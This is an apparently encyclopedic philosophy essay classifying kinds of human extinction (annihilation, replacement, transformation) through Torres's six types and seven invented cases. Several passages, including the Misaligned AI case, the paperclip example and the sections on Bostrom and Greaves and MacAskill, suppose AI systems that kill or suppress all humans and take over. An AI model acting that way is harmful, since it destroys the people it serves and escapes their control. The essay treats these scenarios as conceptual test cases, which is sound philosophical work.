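# Kinds of human extinction: annihilation, replacement and posthuman transformation

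## The dispute, and seven cases to test it on

In the plainest sense, human extinction is the death of the last member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Until the nineteenth century almost nobody in the West believed that this could happen, and philosophers began sustained study of its ethics only about twenty years ago. Much of their work asks whether our extinction would be bad and, if so, why. Writers on the subject also disagree about the more basic question of what "human" covers, and therefore about which futures would count as extinction.

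Suppose two people both say, "We should avoid human extinction." One means that *Homo sapiens* should continue. The other means that there should always be either humans or worthy successors. A successor is whatever takes humanity's place, such as heavily engineered descendants or conscious machines. Both people will agree about preventing nuclear war and engineered plagues. But if someone proposes to build the successors and let *Homo sapiens* fade away, the first will want to stop the project and the second may want to fund it. Émile P. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses an example like this to argue that agreement about avoiding extinction may be only verbal.

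Torres, writing in Salon (2023), thinks most people mean what the first person means. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, also expects a random person to answer that humanity is all living human beings, but she doubts that most people would stand by that answer when pressed. These are philosophers' impressions of ordinary speech, and they do not settle which of the two meanings a person ought to care about.

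### Torres's charge

Torres, who goes by "they", is an American philosopher and historian of ideas, and wrote *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* (2024). They disagree mainly with transhumanists and longtermists. Transhumanism is the view that we should use technology to change human nature and exceed its present limits. Transhumanists hope for changes ranging from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. They look forward to posthumans, beings that would descend from us or be made by us and have capacities far beyond ours. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time, largely because far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

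The number of future people depends on what counts as a person. Torres cites longtermist estimates of at least 10^58 future people across the universe, on the assumption that our descendants spread through space and create digital people living in computer simulations. Such numbers explain why the two movements overlap and why the word "human" causes problems. Someone who wants humanity to survive for the sake of 10^58 mostly digital lives has no obvious reason to insist that *Homo sapiens* still exist alongside them.

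In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as one bundle. *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains the less familiar ones. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create many kinds of posthuman minds, while singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalists try to improve how people reason and decide, and effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can.

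Brennan grants that the label describes something real. People in Silicon Valley who disagree fiercely about whether to pause AI research still tend to believe that human minds are nothing special and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres, a former longtermist, writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. If Brennan is right, we can't use a transhumanist's wish for our species to disappear as evidence about a longtermist who has never expressed it, and must instead look at what each writer claims.

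Torres alleges that many people in these movements are pro-extinctionists. Pro-extinctionism is, roughly, the view that our species should go extinct or that its absence would be better. The term usually brings to mind groups like the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere and wants no successors to take our place. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres argues that the term also fits people who devote themselves to preventing "human extinction", because they dread only an extinction that leaves no successors. Torres claims that once posthumans have arrived, some of these people would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* and most of the others would not mind it. Torres expects many of them to reject the label. Torres also says that they are not a pro-extinctionist themself, though they have some sympathy with the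 arguments.

On May 1, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company wanted to build tools that augment people and "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, replied that such plans lead to replacement, and recalled a 2017 blog post in which Altman had proposed that humans "merge" with machines to survive artificial superintelligence. Altman's two statements are consistent if a person can survive merging, because then nobody has been replaced, just as a surgeon doesn't replace a patient by fitting a pacemaker. Torres accepts that people with pacemakers and cochlear implants are still human, but holds that people uploaded to computers would be so different from us that we would classify them as a new species. So "replace" is no clearer than "extinction", and an argument about one soon becomes an argument about the other.

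### Annihilation, replacement and transformation

It helps to distinguish three outcomes. In *annihilation*, humans disappear and no successor follows. In *replacement*, humans disappear and beings of a separate line, such as AI systems, take their place. In *transformation*, humans or their descendants change, by continuous steps, into another kind of being. Torres has a finer list, with at least six kinds of extinction, but we can tell these three apart by asking whether anything follows us and, if so, whether it is continuous with us.

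A successor to humanity has to do more than come after it. Beetles might thrive after a global catastrophe, but nobody thinks they would have taken humanity's place. Writers who define humanity broadly, so that it includes successors, disagree about what else a successor needs. Some require only intelligence, while others require a moral status comparable to ours.

Continuity is harder to define, because the word covers several different things. A child is continuous with its parents by birth but has none of their memories. An upload, if the technology worked, would have all of a person's memories but no body that grew out of a human one. An AI system trained on human writing would have neither human ancestors nor anyone's memories, though most of its knowledge would have come from us. People who care about bloodlines will therefore draw the line between transformation and replacement in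 a different place from people who care about memory and character.

The division also leaves out much that people care about when they judge an outcome. Replacement could come by massacre or by a falling birth rate. Everyone could freely choose transformation, or a government could impose it. The definition of transformation also doesn't require everyone to take part, so some humans might change while others stay as they are.

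### The seven cases

Philosophers commonly test a definition on invented cases. Finneron-Burns does this for "humanity" with several, including one in which we all upload our minds to machines. Real futures would be messier, but invented cases let us hold most of the facts fixed and change one or two at a time.

1. *Asteroid.* A large asteroid strikes the Earth and everyone dies within months. No machines keep running, and no other intelligent species ever evolves here.
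2. *Childless.* Everyone freely decides to have no children. People live out full and tolerable lives, the last of them dies about 120 years later, and nothing follows.
3. *Gradual enhancement.* Over many generations, parents edit the genes of their children. Each generation closely resembles the one before it, and no one dies early. Every family takes part, and the descendants end up as a new species that could not interbreed with us.
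4. *Mass uploading.* Everyone agrees to a brain scan, and computers then run an emulation of each person's mind. The process destroys the bodies.
5. *AI heirs.* Humans dwindle by choice, just as in Childless, but they leave the world to conscious AI systems whose lives go well and who carry on with science, art and friendship.
6. *Misaligned AI.* An AI whose goals are not the ones its makers intended kills everyone in the course of a week. It is highly intelligent and has no consciousness, and it carries on with its own goals.
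7. *Coexistence.* Posthumans arise, and unmodified humans live on beside them in stable numbers.

Asteroid and Childless end with the same empty planet but differ in how it became empty. Some philosophers think this difference is crucial. According to Torres, Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in people voluntarily not having children, even if our species died out as a result, and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Torres mostly agrees. But Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because it would prevent so much happiness.

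Childless simplifies what an actual decline would be like in two ways. First, humanity could die out without everyone going childless. If birth rates stayed below replacement, the population would eventually vanish, and it might collapse sooner, since a species needs some minimum number of members to maintain its genetic diversity (estimates for humans range from 150 to 40,000). Second, the last generation might be miserable. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew the end was near would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value, and David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children at all, accepts that creating a few more people might be justified to ease the ending. The case excludes this misery by stipulation, so anyone who still objects to Childless must be objecting to something other than suffering or early death.

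The humans in AI heirs die out in the same way as in Childless, but machines remain afterwards. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that if artificial creatures would have better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and let them have the planet's resources. Truthdig quotes the Google co-founder Larry Page expressing a similar view, calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. AI heirs is gentler than some versions of the idea because nobody forces the humans out. The case also assumes that the machines are conscious, which would be very hard to establish in real life.

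In Misaligned AI, everyone dies by violence, as in Asteroid, but something intelligent is left over. AI heirs differs from Childless in roughly the same way. The case follows a scenario that Torres uses, in which a superintelligence kills everyone within a week by means that we could not even in principle understand, and then harvests the atoms of our bodies for its own purposes. Torres does not think this likely and uses it only to ask what would be bad about it. This report adds the stipulation that the AI lacks consciousness, because a conscious killer might have a life worth living, and some people would then want to weigh that life against ours. With an unconscious AI, the intelligence left in the world has no experiences.

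Gradual enhancement and Mass uploading challenge the idea of continuity. Gradual enhancement takes centuries, and nobody loses a parent or a child before their time. Finneron-Burns quotes Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom both transhumanists and longtermists draw on, as saying that if our species changed itself so much that it could no longer interbreed with present humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". She adds in a note that evolution could produce the same result without any technology.

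Mass uploading could be completed within a year. Bostrom defines an upload as a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the brain's computations, and Finneron-Burns uses the same definition. The case assumes that a successful transfer preserves the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It leaves open whether the upload *is* the person who was scanned or a very good copy of someone who died in the process, because the two answers imply very different fates for eight billion people. Some people would take the chance; according to Torres, Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

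In Coexistence, humans survive alongside posthumans. The transhumanist Ben Goertzel has suggested that "legacy humans" could persist into the posthuman era. Torres replies in Truthdig that these humans might end up in pens, like gorillas in a zoo, or as pets. Torres also doubts that the arrangement would last, since posthumans would have their own uses for whatever resources we consumed, and may well be right about that. But the case is set up so that humans survive because whether a person who hopes for posthumans thereby hopes for our disappearance is a question about that person's values. We can then ask it without first predicting whether posthumans would put up with us.

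## Torres's six kinds of extinction

*Homo sapiens* is gone by the end of every case except Coexistence. Torres names six types of extinction to tell such endings apart, but their articles for general readers introduce only some of them. Torres (2023) mentions only final extinction in *The ethics of human extinction*, an essay for Aeon, and adds terminal and normative extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023). Torres mentions phyletic extinction in a comment on *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a Daily Nous post announcing a survey for philosophers.

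The other two are very probably demographic and premature extinction. None of these shorter pieces defines them, so their definitions below are reconstructions, as is the minimal definition they start from.

### From a minimal definition to six types

Human extinction in the minimal sense has happened if there were tokens of the type "humanity" at one time and there are none at a later time. A type is a kind of thing, and its tokens are the individual things of that kind, so if humanity is a species, its tokens are individual people.

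This leaves open how the number reached zero, whether it will stay there, what exists afterwards, and whether humanity had anything left to do. Each of the six types adds a condition on one of these points. Throughout, "humanity" has its narrow sense, the species *Homo sapiens*, unless noted otherwise.

- *Demographic extinction*: the population shrinks to zero, because people die and too few are born to replace them.
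- *Phyletic extinction*: *Homo sapiens* disappears by becoming a new species.
- *Terminal extinction*: *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. In symbols, H(t) = 0 for every t from T2 onwards.
- *Final extinction*: terminal extinction happens, and we have no successors that take our place.
- *Normative extinction*: we have successors, but they lack something that they ought to have.
- *Premature extinction*: humanity disappears before it has reached some goal or finished some task.

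The condition for demographic extinction has to specify how the number of humans reaches zero. If it required only that the number reach zero, it would add nothing to the minimal definition, and gradual enhancement would count as demographic extinction even though every generation in that case has plenty of children.

Extinction is premature only relative to some goal. One candidate comes from what Torres calls the argument from unfinished business, which Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, discusses in an essay on Torres's book. Some writers think that extinction would be terrible because it would cut short work shared by many generations, such as building a civilization under the rule of law. Torres is partly sympathetic and would find it a pity if we vanished before science had produced a complete account of reality, but regards that as a preference and not a moral claim.

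Whether an extinction counts as premature depends on the goal. Torres estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, so someone who wants us to use all of that time will call almost any extinction premature. But Torres also expects Darwinian evolution to turn us into a new species within the next million years, whatever we do with technology. By the billion-year standard, even this natural end of *Homo sapiens* would come far too early. That sounds odd, and I suspect that most people who talk about premature extinction are thinking of a broader humanity that includes our descendants.

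Humanity can also miss a goal without going extinct. The longtermist Toby Ord, whom Torres quotes, thinks that keeping humanity as it is now forever might squander most of its potential. If he is right, the loss that makes premature extinction bad could occur while *Homo sapiens* is alive and well.

Two of the six words have also had other meanings. In the Daily Nous comment, Torres used "terminal extinction" to mean that the population falls to zero, stays there forever and leaves no successors, which Torres now calls final extinction. Torres explained there that most of the survey's roughly 50 questions were about extinction in that sense. So a philosopher who answered that our extinction would be bad may have had no view about humans giving way to posthumans.

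Mantella applies "phyletic" more broadly than Torres, to any end of the species. In Mantella's sense, we would undergo phyletic extinction if we died and left an AI behind as our "spiritual heir". Torres's comment links the word to *Homo sapiens* becoming something else. This narrower meaning is more useful because no other word on the list refers to that process.

### How the types relate

Final extinction is terminal extinction with the added condition that nothing takes our place, so it entails terminal extinction, but not the reverse. People's attitudes to extinction can depend entirely on this difference. On Torres's account, the roboticist Hans Moravec holds that the end of *Homo sapiens* would be a great tragedy, unless it coincided with the creation of machines to replace us, in which case it would be very good. This position would be incoherent if terminal and final extinction were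 the same.

A population can also reach zero without staying there. Suppose that a thousand years after Mass uploading, the uploads use stored genetic records to grow a new population of biological humans. There were humans at T1 and there were none at T2, so the minimal definition is satisfied. The extinction was demographic as well, at least if we are counting living bodies. But it was not terminal, because *Homo sapiens* came back. (A biologist might deny that the new population belongs to the old species, in which case the extinction would be terminal after all.)

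Nobody could ever confirm that an extinction was terminal, because the claim covers all later times. This hardly matters in Asteroid, where nobody is left to revive us, but it matters more when we have successors. Beings with the technology to replace us might well be able to bring us back. In that case, whether our extinction was terminal would depend on whether they ever chose to do so.

A terminal extinction is final if we have no successors, and normative if we have successors that lack something they ought to have. It is neither if our successors lack nothing important. An extinction therefore cannot be both final and normative.

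None of the six terms refers specifically to the outcome in which *Homo sapiens* is gone and its successors are everything we think they should be. "Terminal extinction" includes that outcome, but it also includes an asteroid impact that kills everyone. The gap is strange because Torres's disagreement with transhumanists and longtermists is mostly about that outcome.

### Classifying the seven cases

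To fill in a table, we must set two standards that the definitions leave open. For normative extinction, we require that successors be conscious. For premature extinction, we take the goal to be Torres's complete account of reality, and assume that people have not reached it when *Homo sapiens* disappears. Successors may finish the work for us. We also assume that nobody revives the species later.

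| Case | Demographic | Phyletic | Terminal | Final | Normative | Premature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Childless | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradual enhancement | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mass uploading | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI heirs | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misaligned AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
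| Coexistence | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The entries for Mass uploading and Misaligned AI need explaining. In a comment, Torres describes phyletic extinction as *Homo sapiens* becoming a posthuman species, and someone who thinks that people survive uploading could say that this happens in Mass uploading. But an upload is not a human's offspring in the way a child is, so a biologist would probably not call it phyletic extinction. In Misaligned AI, the machine might complete physics as a means to its own ends, but it is unclear whether that would finish humanity's unfinished business, since nobody would understand the result.

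Asteroid and Childless have identical rows. All six types concern what disappears and what follows, so they don't distinguish between people dying in terror and people dying of old age. Torres addresses that difference separately, by distinguishing the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct.

Gradual enhancement and AI heirs have the same entries for terminal, final, normative and premature extinction, and differ only under "demographic" and "phyletic". Terminal and final extinction, the terms Torres relies on most in popular articles, therefore distinguish annihilation from everything else but do not distinguish transformation from replacement. Torres's Salon article describes two such futures side by side. In one, genetic engineering gives rise to a posthuman species. In the other, computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines, and humans then dwindle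 away. Torres remarks that the machines would be a distinct lineage, but the two futures are the same in terms of terminal and final extinction.

This can misdescribe people's views. A woman might be happy for her remote descendants to belong to a new species but appalled if machines inherited the Earth. If asked whether she accepts terminal extinction so long as it isn't final, she couldn't answer yes or no without misleading us. And if Torres is right about evolution, anyone who opposes terminal extinction without qualification has to oppose the ordinary course of nature over the next million years. Most people who say that our species should survive presumably don't mean to oppose that.

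"Phyletic" separates the two cases in the table, but it fits mixed cases less well. In Torres's Salon example, posthumans appear within one or two generations, perhaps with brains connected to the internet and bodies that never age, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out afterwards. The posthumans are our biological descendants, but the last humans die without becoming posthuman, much as the last humans do in the AI heirs case. The species ends demographically while one branch of its descendants survives, so we would need to describe both the branch that changed and the branch that didn't.

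### What counts as a successor?

Every "No" in the "Final" column except the one for Coexistence depends on humanity having a successor. In the Salon article, Torres defines a successor as "anything that succeeds or comes after us". An AI that kills everyone outlasts us, so it counts as our successor, and our extinction is not final. Torres accepts this result and describes the killing as parricide.

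Read literally, the definition counts beetles and bacteria as successors, so an asteroid would cause final extinction only if it killed all life on Earth. Torres can't intend this, since in the same article final extinction requires that we have no successors "that take our place". Presumably a successor has to be intelligent, or at least do some of the things humans now do.

Intelligence alone does not solve the problem. In a variant of the asteroid case, raccoons' descendants have language, cities and universities fifty million years after the impact. They come after us and, in a fairly natural sense, take our place as the only animals on Earth that do science. If they count as successors, our extinction was not final, although for fifty million years there was nothing on the planet remotely like us. Someone watching the last human die could not have said whether the extinction was final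 without knowing how raccoons would evolve.

Elsewhere Torres's wording is narrower. In Truthdig, Torres writes of our "leaving behind" successors. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, writes that on the broad definition humanity persists as long as our disappearance "coincides with" the emergence of a successor species. A condition about timing would exclude the raccoons' descendants, who arrive much too late. But the condition would need a time limit, and any limit looks arbitrary. If the AI heirs were built to switch themselves on a century after the last human died, most people would still consider them heirs, because we built them and left the world to them.

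That answer suggests that a successor must exist because of us. This condition is also too loose, since the raccoons' descendants might exist because we disappeared and freed the land they needed, just as mammals flourished once the dinosaurs were gone. The condition should be that humans produced the successor, either by having descendants or by building it.

This stricter condition gives the right answer about the raccoons, and the AI heirs count as successors however long they stay switched off. It also raises new puzzles. Suppose people send microbes to a distant planet and, three billion years later, intelligent creatures evolve from them. Humans started the process, but the creatures know nothing of us and share only some chemistry with us. Now suppose the raccoons' descendants dig up our libraries, learn to read them and continue our mathematics. We did not produce them, but they have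 inherited much more from us than the creatures on the distant planet have. People who care about the survival of knowledge or culture may prefer to call the raccoons' descendants our successors, but they can't if a successor must be something we produced.

The table is the same whichever of these conditions we choose, because the enhanced descendants, the uploads, the AI heirs and the misaligned AI all exist at or soon after our disappearance, and humans made all of them. The causal condition therefore does not exclude the misaligned AI that kills us. A closer relationship to us would not make a takeover less violent, either. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an earlier piece by Torres, describes a single uploaded mind that runs far faster than ours and copies itself into a large population, which quickly takes over. Every member of that population has a human past, so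 even if they killed the rest of us, they would be our successors by almost any standard of kinship.

It also matters how long a successor lasts. The misaligned AI might kill everyone and then fail within a week because nobody is left to run the power stations. Gradual enhancement might produce a new species that an asteroid then destroys. Strictly speaking, *Homo sapiens* had a successor in both cases, so its extinction was not final. But Torres describes final extinction as a complete end to the human story, which fits both cases once the successor is gone. The sensible fix is to call extinction final only when the whole line from *Homo sapiens* through its successors has ended.

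### Normative extinction, and whose norms

People who hope for AI heirs usually dread a misaligned AI. Being replaced by either would be terminal but not final extinction, so they need another term, normative extinction, to say what is wrong with the misaligned AI. Torres uses the familiar example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills us and fills the universe with paperclips. On the view that Torres attributes to transhumanists and longtermists, this would be as great a catastrophe as dying out with no successors.

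We could also get this result by defining "successor" to include only things that have whatever successors ought to have. The paperclip maker would then not be a successor, so our extinction would be final and we would not need a separate category. Similarly, some writers count successors as part of humanity only if they have a certain moral status.

I think Torres's arrangement is better. Suppose two people agree on every fact about what the machines do and what, if anything, they feel, but only one of them thinks that machines without feelings are worthless. With Torres's terms, they can agree that our extinction was not final and argue about whether it was normative, which is where they differ. If we put the requirement into "successor", they will instead disagree about whether humanity left anything behind, even though both know that the machines exist. The drawback of Torres's terms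 is that "final" no longer covers everything that people fear, and a casual reader may take "not final" for good news.

The definition of normative extinction does not specify what successors ought to have, but the usual candidate is consciousness. Torres imagines a world exactly like ours, with the same concerts and conversations, except that nobody in it has any experiences. Most of the people Torres criticizes would say that this world has no value. Anyone who agrees will classify Misaligned AI as a normative extinction and AI heirs as something else, as the table does.

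Other requirements change the table. The philosopher Hans Jonas, as Mantella reports, valued humans as the only ethical beings and thought it very important that creatures capable of moral order continue to exist. By that standard, conscious and blissfully happy successors would not be good enough if they had no idea of right and wrong. Efilists, a tiny movement that wants to end all life because life involves suffering, would rather we had no successors, according to Truthdig. But if they object to successors because successors would suffer, it is hard to see why they would object to a machine that feels nothing, and the lack of consciousness that makes Misaligned AI so bleak for most people would count in its favor.

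At one extreme, somebody might require that our successors be *Homo sapiens*. Any other successors would fail this requirement, so for this person every terminal extinction is either final or normative, and AI heirs and Gradual enhancement are both normative extinctions. At the other extreme, somebody might require only that our successors exist, in which case normative extinction can't happen. So we learn very little from a writer's claim that we must avoid normative extinction until we know what the writer requires of our successors.

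The Salon definition of normative extinction applies only when we have successors, but Mantella uses the term more widely, for the loss of whatever properties we think matter about being human. In this sense, a species can undergo normative extinction while still alive. Mantella's example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives without something we might call humanity. He adds that if climate change gets bad enough, people in the nearer future might live in ways we would hardly recognize as human, even though an anthropologist would recognize their skeletons as human.

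We can fit this wider use to the minimal definition by taking "humanity" to mean beings that can speak, reason and judge, instead of a species. There were tokens of that type at T1. By T2, the time of the film, the humans are mute and live like animals, so they no longer qualify, but the apes do, since they speak, reason and even put the hero on trial. On this definition, humanity has not gone extinct in *Planet of the Apes*.

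## What "humanity" refers to: a species, its successors or its capacities

Several leading longtermists deliberately define "humanity" to include beings outside our species, though few people would use the word for the talking apes in the film, however well they reason.

### Three broad definitions

In a 2013 paper that Finneron-Burns discusses, Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". A being could meet this definition without a human body, human ancestors or the capacity to feel anything.

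Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any of our descendants "with at least comparable moral status", including non-biological ones. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. They think it plausible that conscious AI systems would have at least as much moral status as we do.

Greaves and MacAskill's broad definition of "human" affects how many future people they count. If civilization spreads across the Milky Way, they expect about 10^36 future lives, or 10^45 if digital life is possible. Their most cautious estimate is 10^14, or ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years. Torres expects us to evolve into a new species within that time. If so, even this estimate includes people who are not *Homo sapiens* and can be counted only under the broad definition.

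In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) speaks mostly of humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. But he adds that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, meaning beings that can consider what is right and act on it, "humanity" should include them. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes this passage.

A newborn baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent, because it can't weigh reasons. If our machines turned out to be very happy and clever but had no sense of right and wrong, Greaves and MacAskill could count them as human, but Ord's extension would not cover them. Ord might include machines that were scrupulously moral but had no experiences, if such machines are possible, while Greaves and MacAskill probably would not. Bostrom's definition covers both kinds of machine.

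Bostrom's definition also seems to include the machine that kills everyone in Misaligned AI. That machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so humanity would count as surviving even after every human was dead. Bostrom could reply that a machine isn't "life", but that would also exclude uploads and the AI heirs, making the definition much narrower than he wanted.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and makes two corrections. First, only a premature extinction should count, because humanity will end eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. Second, the species itself should not be our concern. In her view, humans are special because of their intelligence and high capacity for well-being, so if another kind of being had both and replaced us, this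 need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view". The corrected definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Adding "sentient" means that the unfeeling killer no longer counts as a continuation of humanity. But Greaves concedes in a note that a takeover by unfeeling AI need not be a catastrophe either, if the AI then creates many other beings whose lives go well. She ultimately wants a future full of good lives, and a sentient successor is only one way to get it.

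The raccoons' descendants from the previous section are intelligent and originated on Earth, so Bostrom's phrase covers them. But *Are existential risks just about humanity?* also quotes Bostrom as writing in 2009 that the fate of a species that evolved to fill our place "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". The post therefore refers to humanity "or its descendants" instead. Greaves, by contrast, explicitly allows for a takeover by a competitor species. Someone who asks only whether the future contains good lives has no reason to care whether the beings living them descended from raccoons or humans.

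### Why leave the species out?

Biologists commonly treat two populations as one species if their members can interbreed. In defending his definition, Bostrom says he sees no reason to think that this concept "tracks what we have reason to value". If our descendants could no longer have children with people like us, but still fell in love, wrote music and looked after their parents, it would be hard to say what was missing. Bostrom concludes that a change of species is not bad in itself and might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into.

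This argument works only against people who think that interbreeding is what makes humans valuable, and hardly anyone thinks that. It doesn't show that "Earth-originating intelligent life" is a better criterion. The killer in Misaligned AI fits that description but has nothing most of us value. And if the ability to interbreed is morally irrelevant, an origin on Earth seems irrelevant too. Greaves answers this second objection by saying that we want to know how much value we would lose if life from Earth ended, and a flourishing alien civilization in another galaxy would not reduce that loss.

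Bostrom goes further and writes that permanently foreclosing every transformation of this kind might itself be an existential catastrophe. A world treaty could, for example, forever ban genetic enhancement, uploading and anything else that might turn people into posthumans, and people could then live in peace and good health for as long as the Earth can support them. For someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue, this is close to the best possible outcome, but for Bostrom it might be an existential catastrophe, like the asteroid.

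His 2013 definition of existential risk covers both. A threat counts if it would bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or if it would forever ruin most of that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. The treaty counts as the second kind of threat if posthuman lives would be enormously better than ours.

It is less clear whether the people under the treaty have suffered a catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) described a "terminal" risk as one that annihilates people or irreversibly cripples them, greatly reducing their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". But people who support the treaty may aspire to the lives they already have. To call their future catastrophic, we would have to say that they can lose something enormous that they don't want, or that the loss consists in posthumans never existing. Some philosophers accept claims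 like these, but neither follows from the observation that species boundaries are morally arbitrary.

### Where transformation falls among the catastrophes

The 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four groups, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends.

- *Bangs*: Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, through accident or a deliberate act.
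- *Crunches*: human life continues in some form, but humankind can never develop into posthumanity.
- *Shrieks*: we do become posthuman, but only in a form that leaves out most of the good things posthumanity could have been.
- *Whimpers*: posthumans build a civilization that slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny fraction of them.

Transformation itself is not on the list of catastrophes. Becoming posthuman is not a catastrophe if it goes well, and is a shriek or a whimper if it goes badly. If something permanently prevents it, the result is a crunch, and the treaty belongs in this category. Gradual enhancement could therefore be a success, a shriek or a whimper, depending on what our descendants are like, and the end of *Homo sapiens* does not affect the classification.

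Childless is harder to classify. The decline takes 120 years, which is not very sudden, but human life does not continue and no posthumans arise, so a bang is the only category that could fit. Bostrom mentions voluntary extinction in his discussion of bangs and considers it very unlikely. He adds that if it really were better not to exist, we should not count collective suicide as a disaster, so only an "erroneous" one qualifies. Two people could therefore agree about every event in Childless and still disagree about whether it is a bang, because only one of them thinks the childless generation was right.

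Bostrom also lists badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. In his example, we ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. But the superintelligent machine, which was built on Earth, is still running afterwards, so this disaster is a bang only if "intelligent life" means more than intelligence.

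Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar disaster, an AI takeover, under *non-extinction* outcomes. The AI they describe has an incentive to "eliminate or permanently suppress" human beings, but they classify the takeover this way because the AI might fill the galaxy with a huge workforce of other AIs, whose lives could go well or badly. They still think the result could be at least as bad as extinction. So the death of every human being is on Bostrom's list of extinction risks but may be missing from theirs.

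Ord's shorter list has three kinds of existential catastrophe, each of which destroys humanity's long-term potential: extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilization; and unrecoverable dystopia, which leaves a civilization with little or no value. According to an EA Forum page, he subdivides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. Since Ord's "humanity" includes new moral agents, Gradual enhancement need not be an existential catastrophe. If the new species built a civilization of almost no worth and enjoyed living in it, that would be a *desired dystopia*. The treaty might be one too, if a world of healthy and contented humans realizes almost none of the value that was possible.

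### Three cases against "all living humans"

Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings, which makes it easy to say when humanity has gone extinct. She then describes three futures in which she thinks humanity may be gone even though humans are still alive.

In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves very few people alive, perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children, but they can't rebuild the population. A total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being in the world, would say a few good lives are better than none. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about existential risk would find this comforting.

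In *The Stupid Virus*, an infection spreads worldwide and removes people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but nobody can use complex language, make art or do science. Finneron-Burns compares this with a view that Derek Parfit described, on which extinction would be so bad because it would end progress in the sciences, the arts and justice. People who hold this view have no reason to prefer the virus to extinction, since either would end everything they value.

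In *Hell on Earth*, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government, and extinction might even be a relief. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say that humanity had not survived.

Finneron-Burns finds the same thought in other philosophers. Johann Frick imagines successive generations of humans who do not know that earlier ones existed, so each has to start from scratch. He says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. On her reading, these people have lost their connection to the past and future and to what others have done. Ord writes that cooperation in small bands let humans form "something greater than ourselves". She takes him to mean something that continues while its members come and go.

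### Capacities without humans

Humanity might consist of the capacities missing from her three cases: reason, culture, achievement and flourishing. Finneron-Burns imagines people who have uploaded their minds into robots, and AI systems that have become conscious on their own. Both make discoveries, have emotions and never fall ill. They might have no physical pain and plenty of time for "robot games and leisure". If humanity consists of these capacities, it would continue in the machines even if no human beings were left.

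Some writers accept this. Finneron-Burns replies that they don't seem to be worried about human extinction at all. If only the capacities matter, and humans will almost certainly die out eventually, then perhaps we should put less effort into delaying our extinction and more into ensuring that capable machines exist before then. She suspects that many people would reject this and say that what matters is intelligence in human bodies and flourishing enjoyed by humans. She sympathizes, but insists that they must explain why the bodies matter. Frick's account of why humanity should survive, which she discusses earlier for a different purpose, might provide an explanation.

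Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the fitting response to such value is to sustain it.

The two reasons lead to different conclusions about timing. Suppose many trillions of happy people all lived at once and then died out. If only the number of happy lives counts, this is no worse than the same number of people living one generation after another over a much longer period. Frick wants to say that we have a reason to prolong humanity that isn't a reason to increase the number of people alive at any one time. He points out that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it.

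Finneron-Burns finds an ambiguity here. We protect the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die. If respecting the value of humans never requires us to create more of them, then it permits extinction, and Frick has confirmed to her that he does not intend this. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx. Someone who wants to preserve a forest has to replace the trees that die but doesn't have to plant other forests. This comparison seems to give Frick the result he needs, that sustaining humanity requires enough new people to keep it going but not as many as possible. It doesn't settle how many people are enough.

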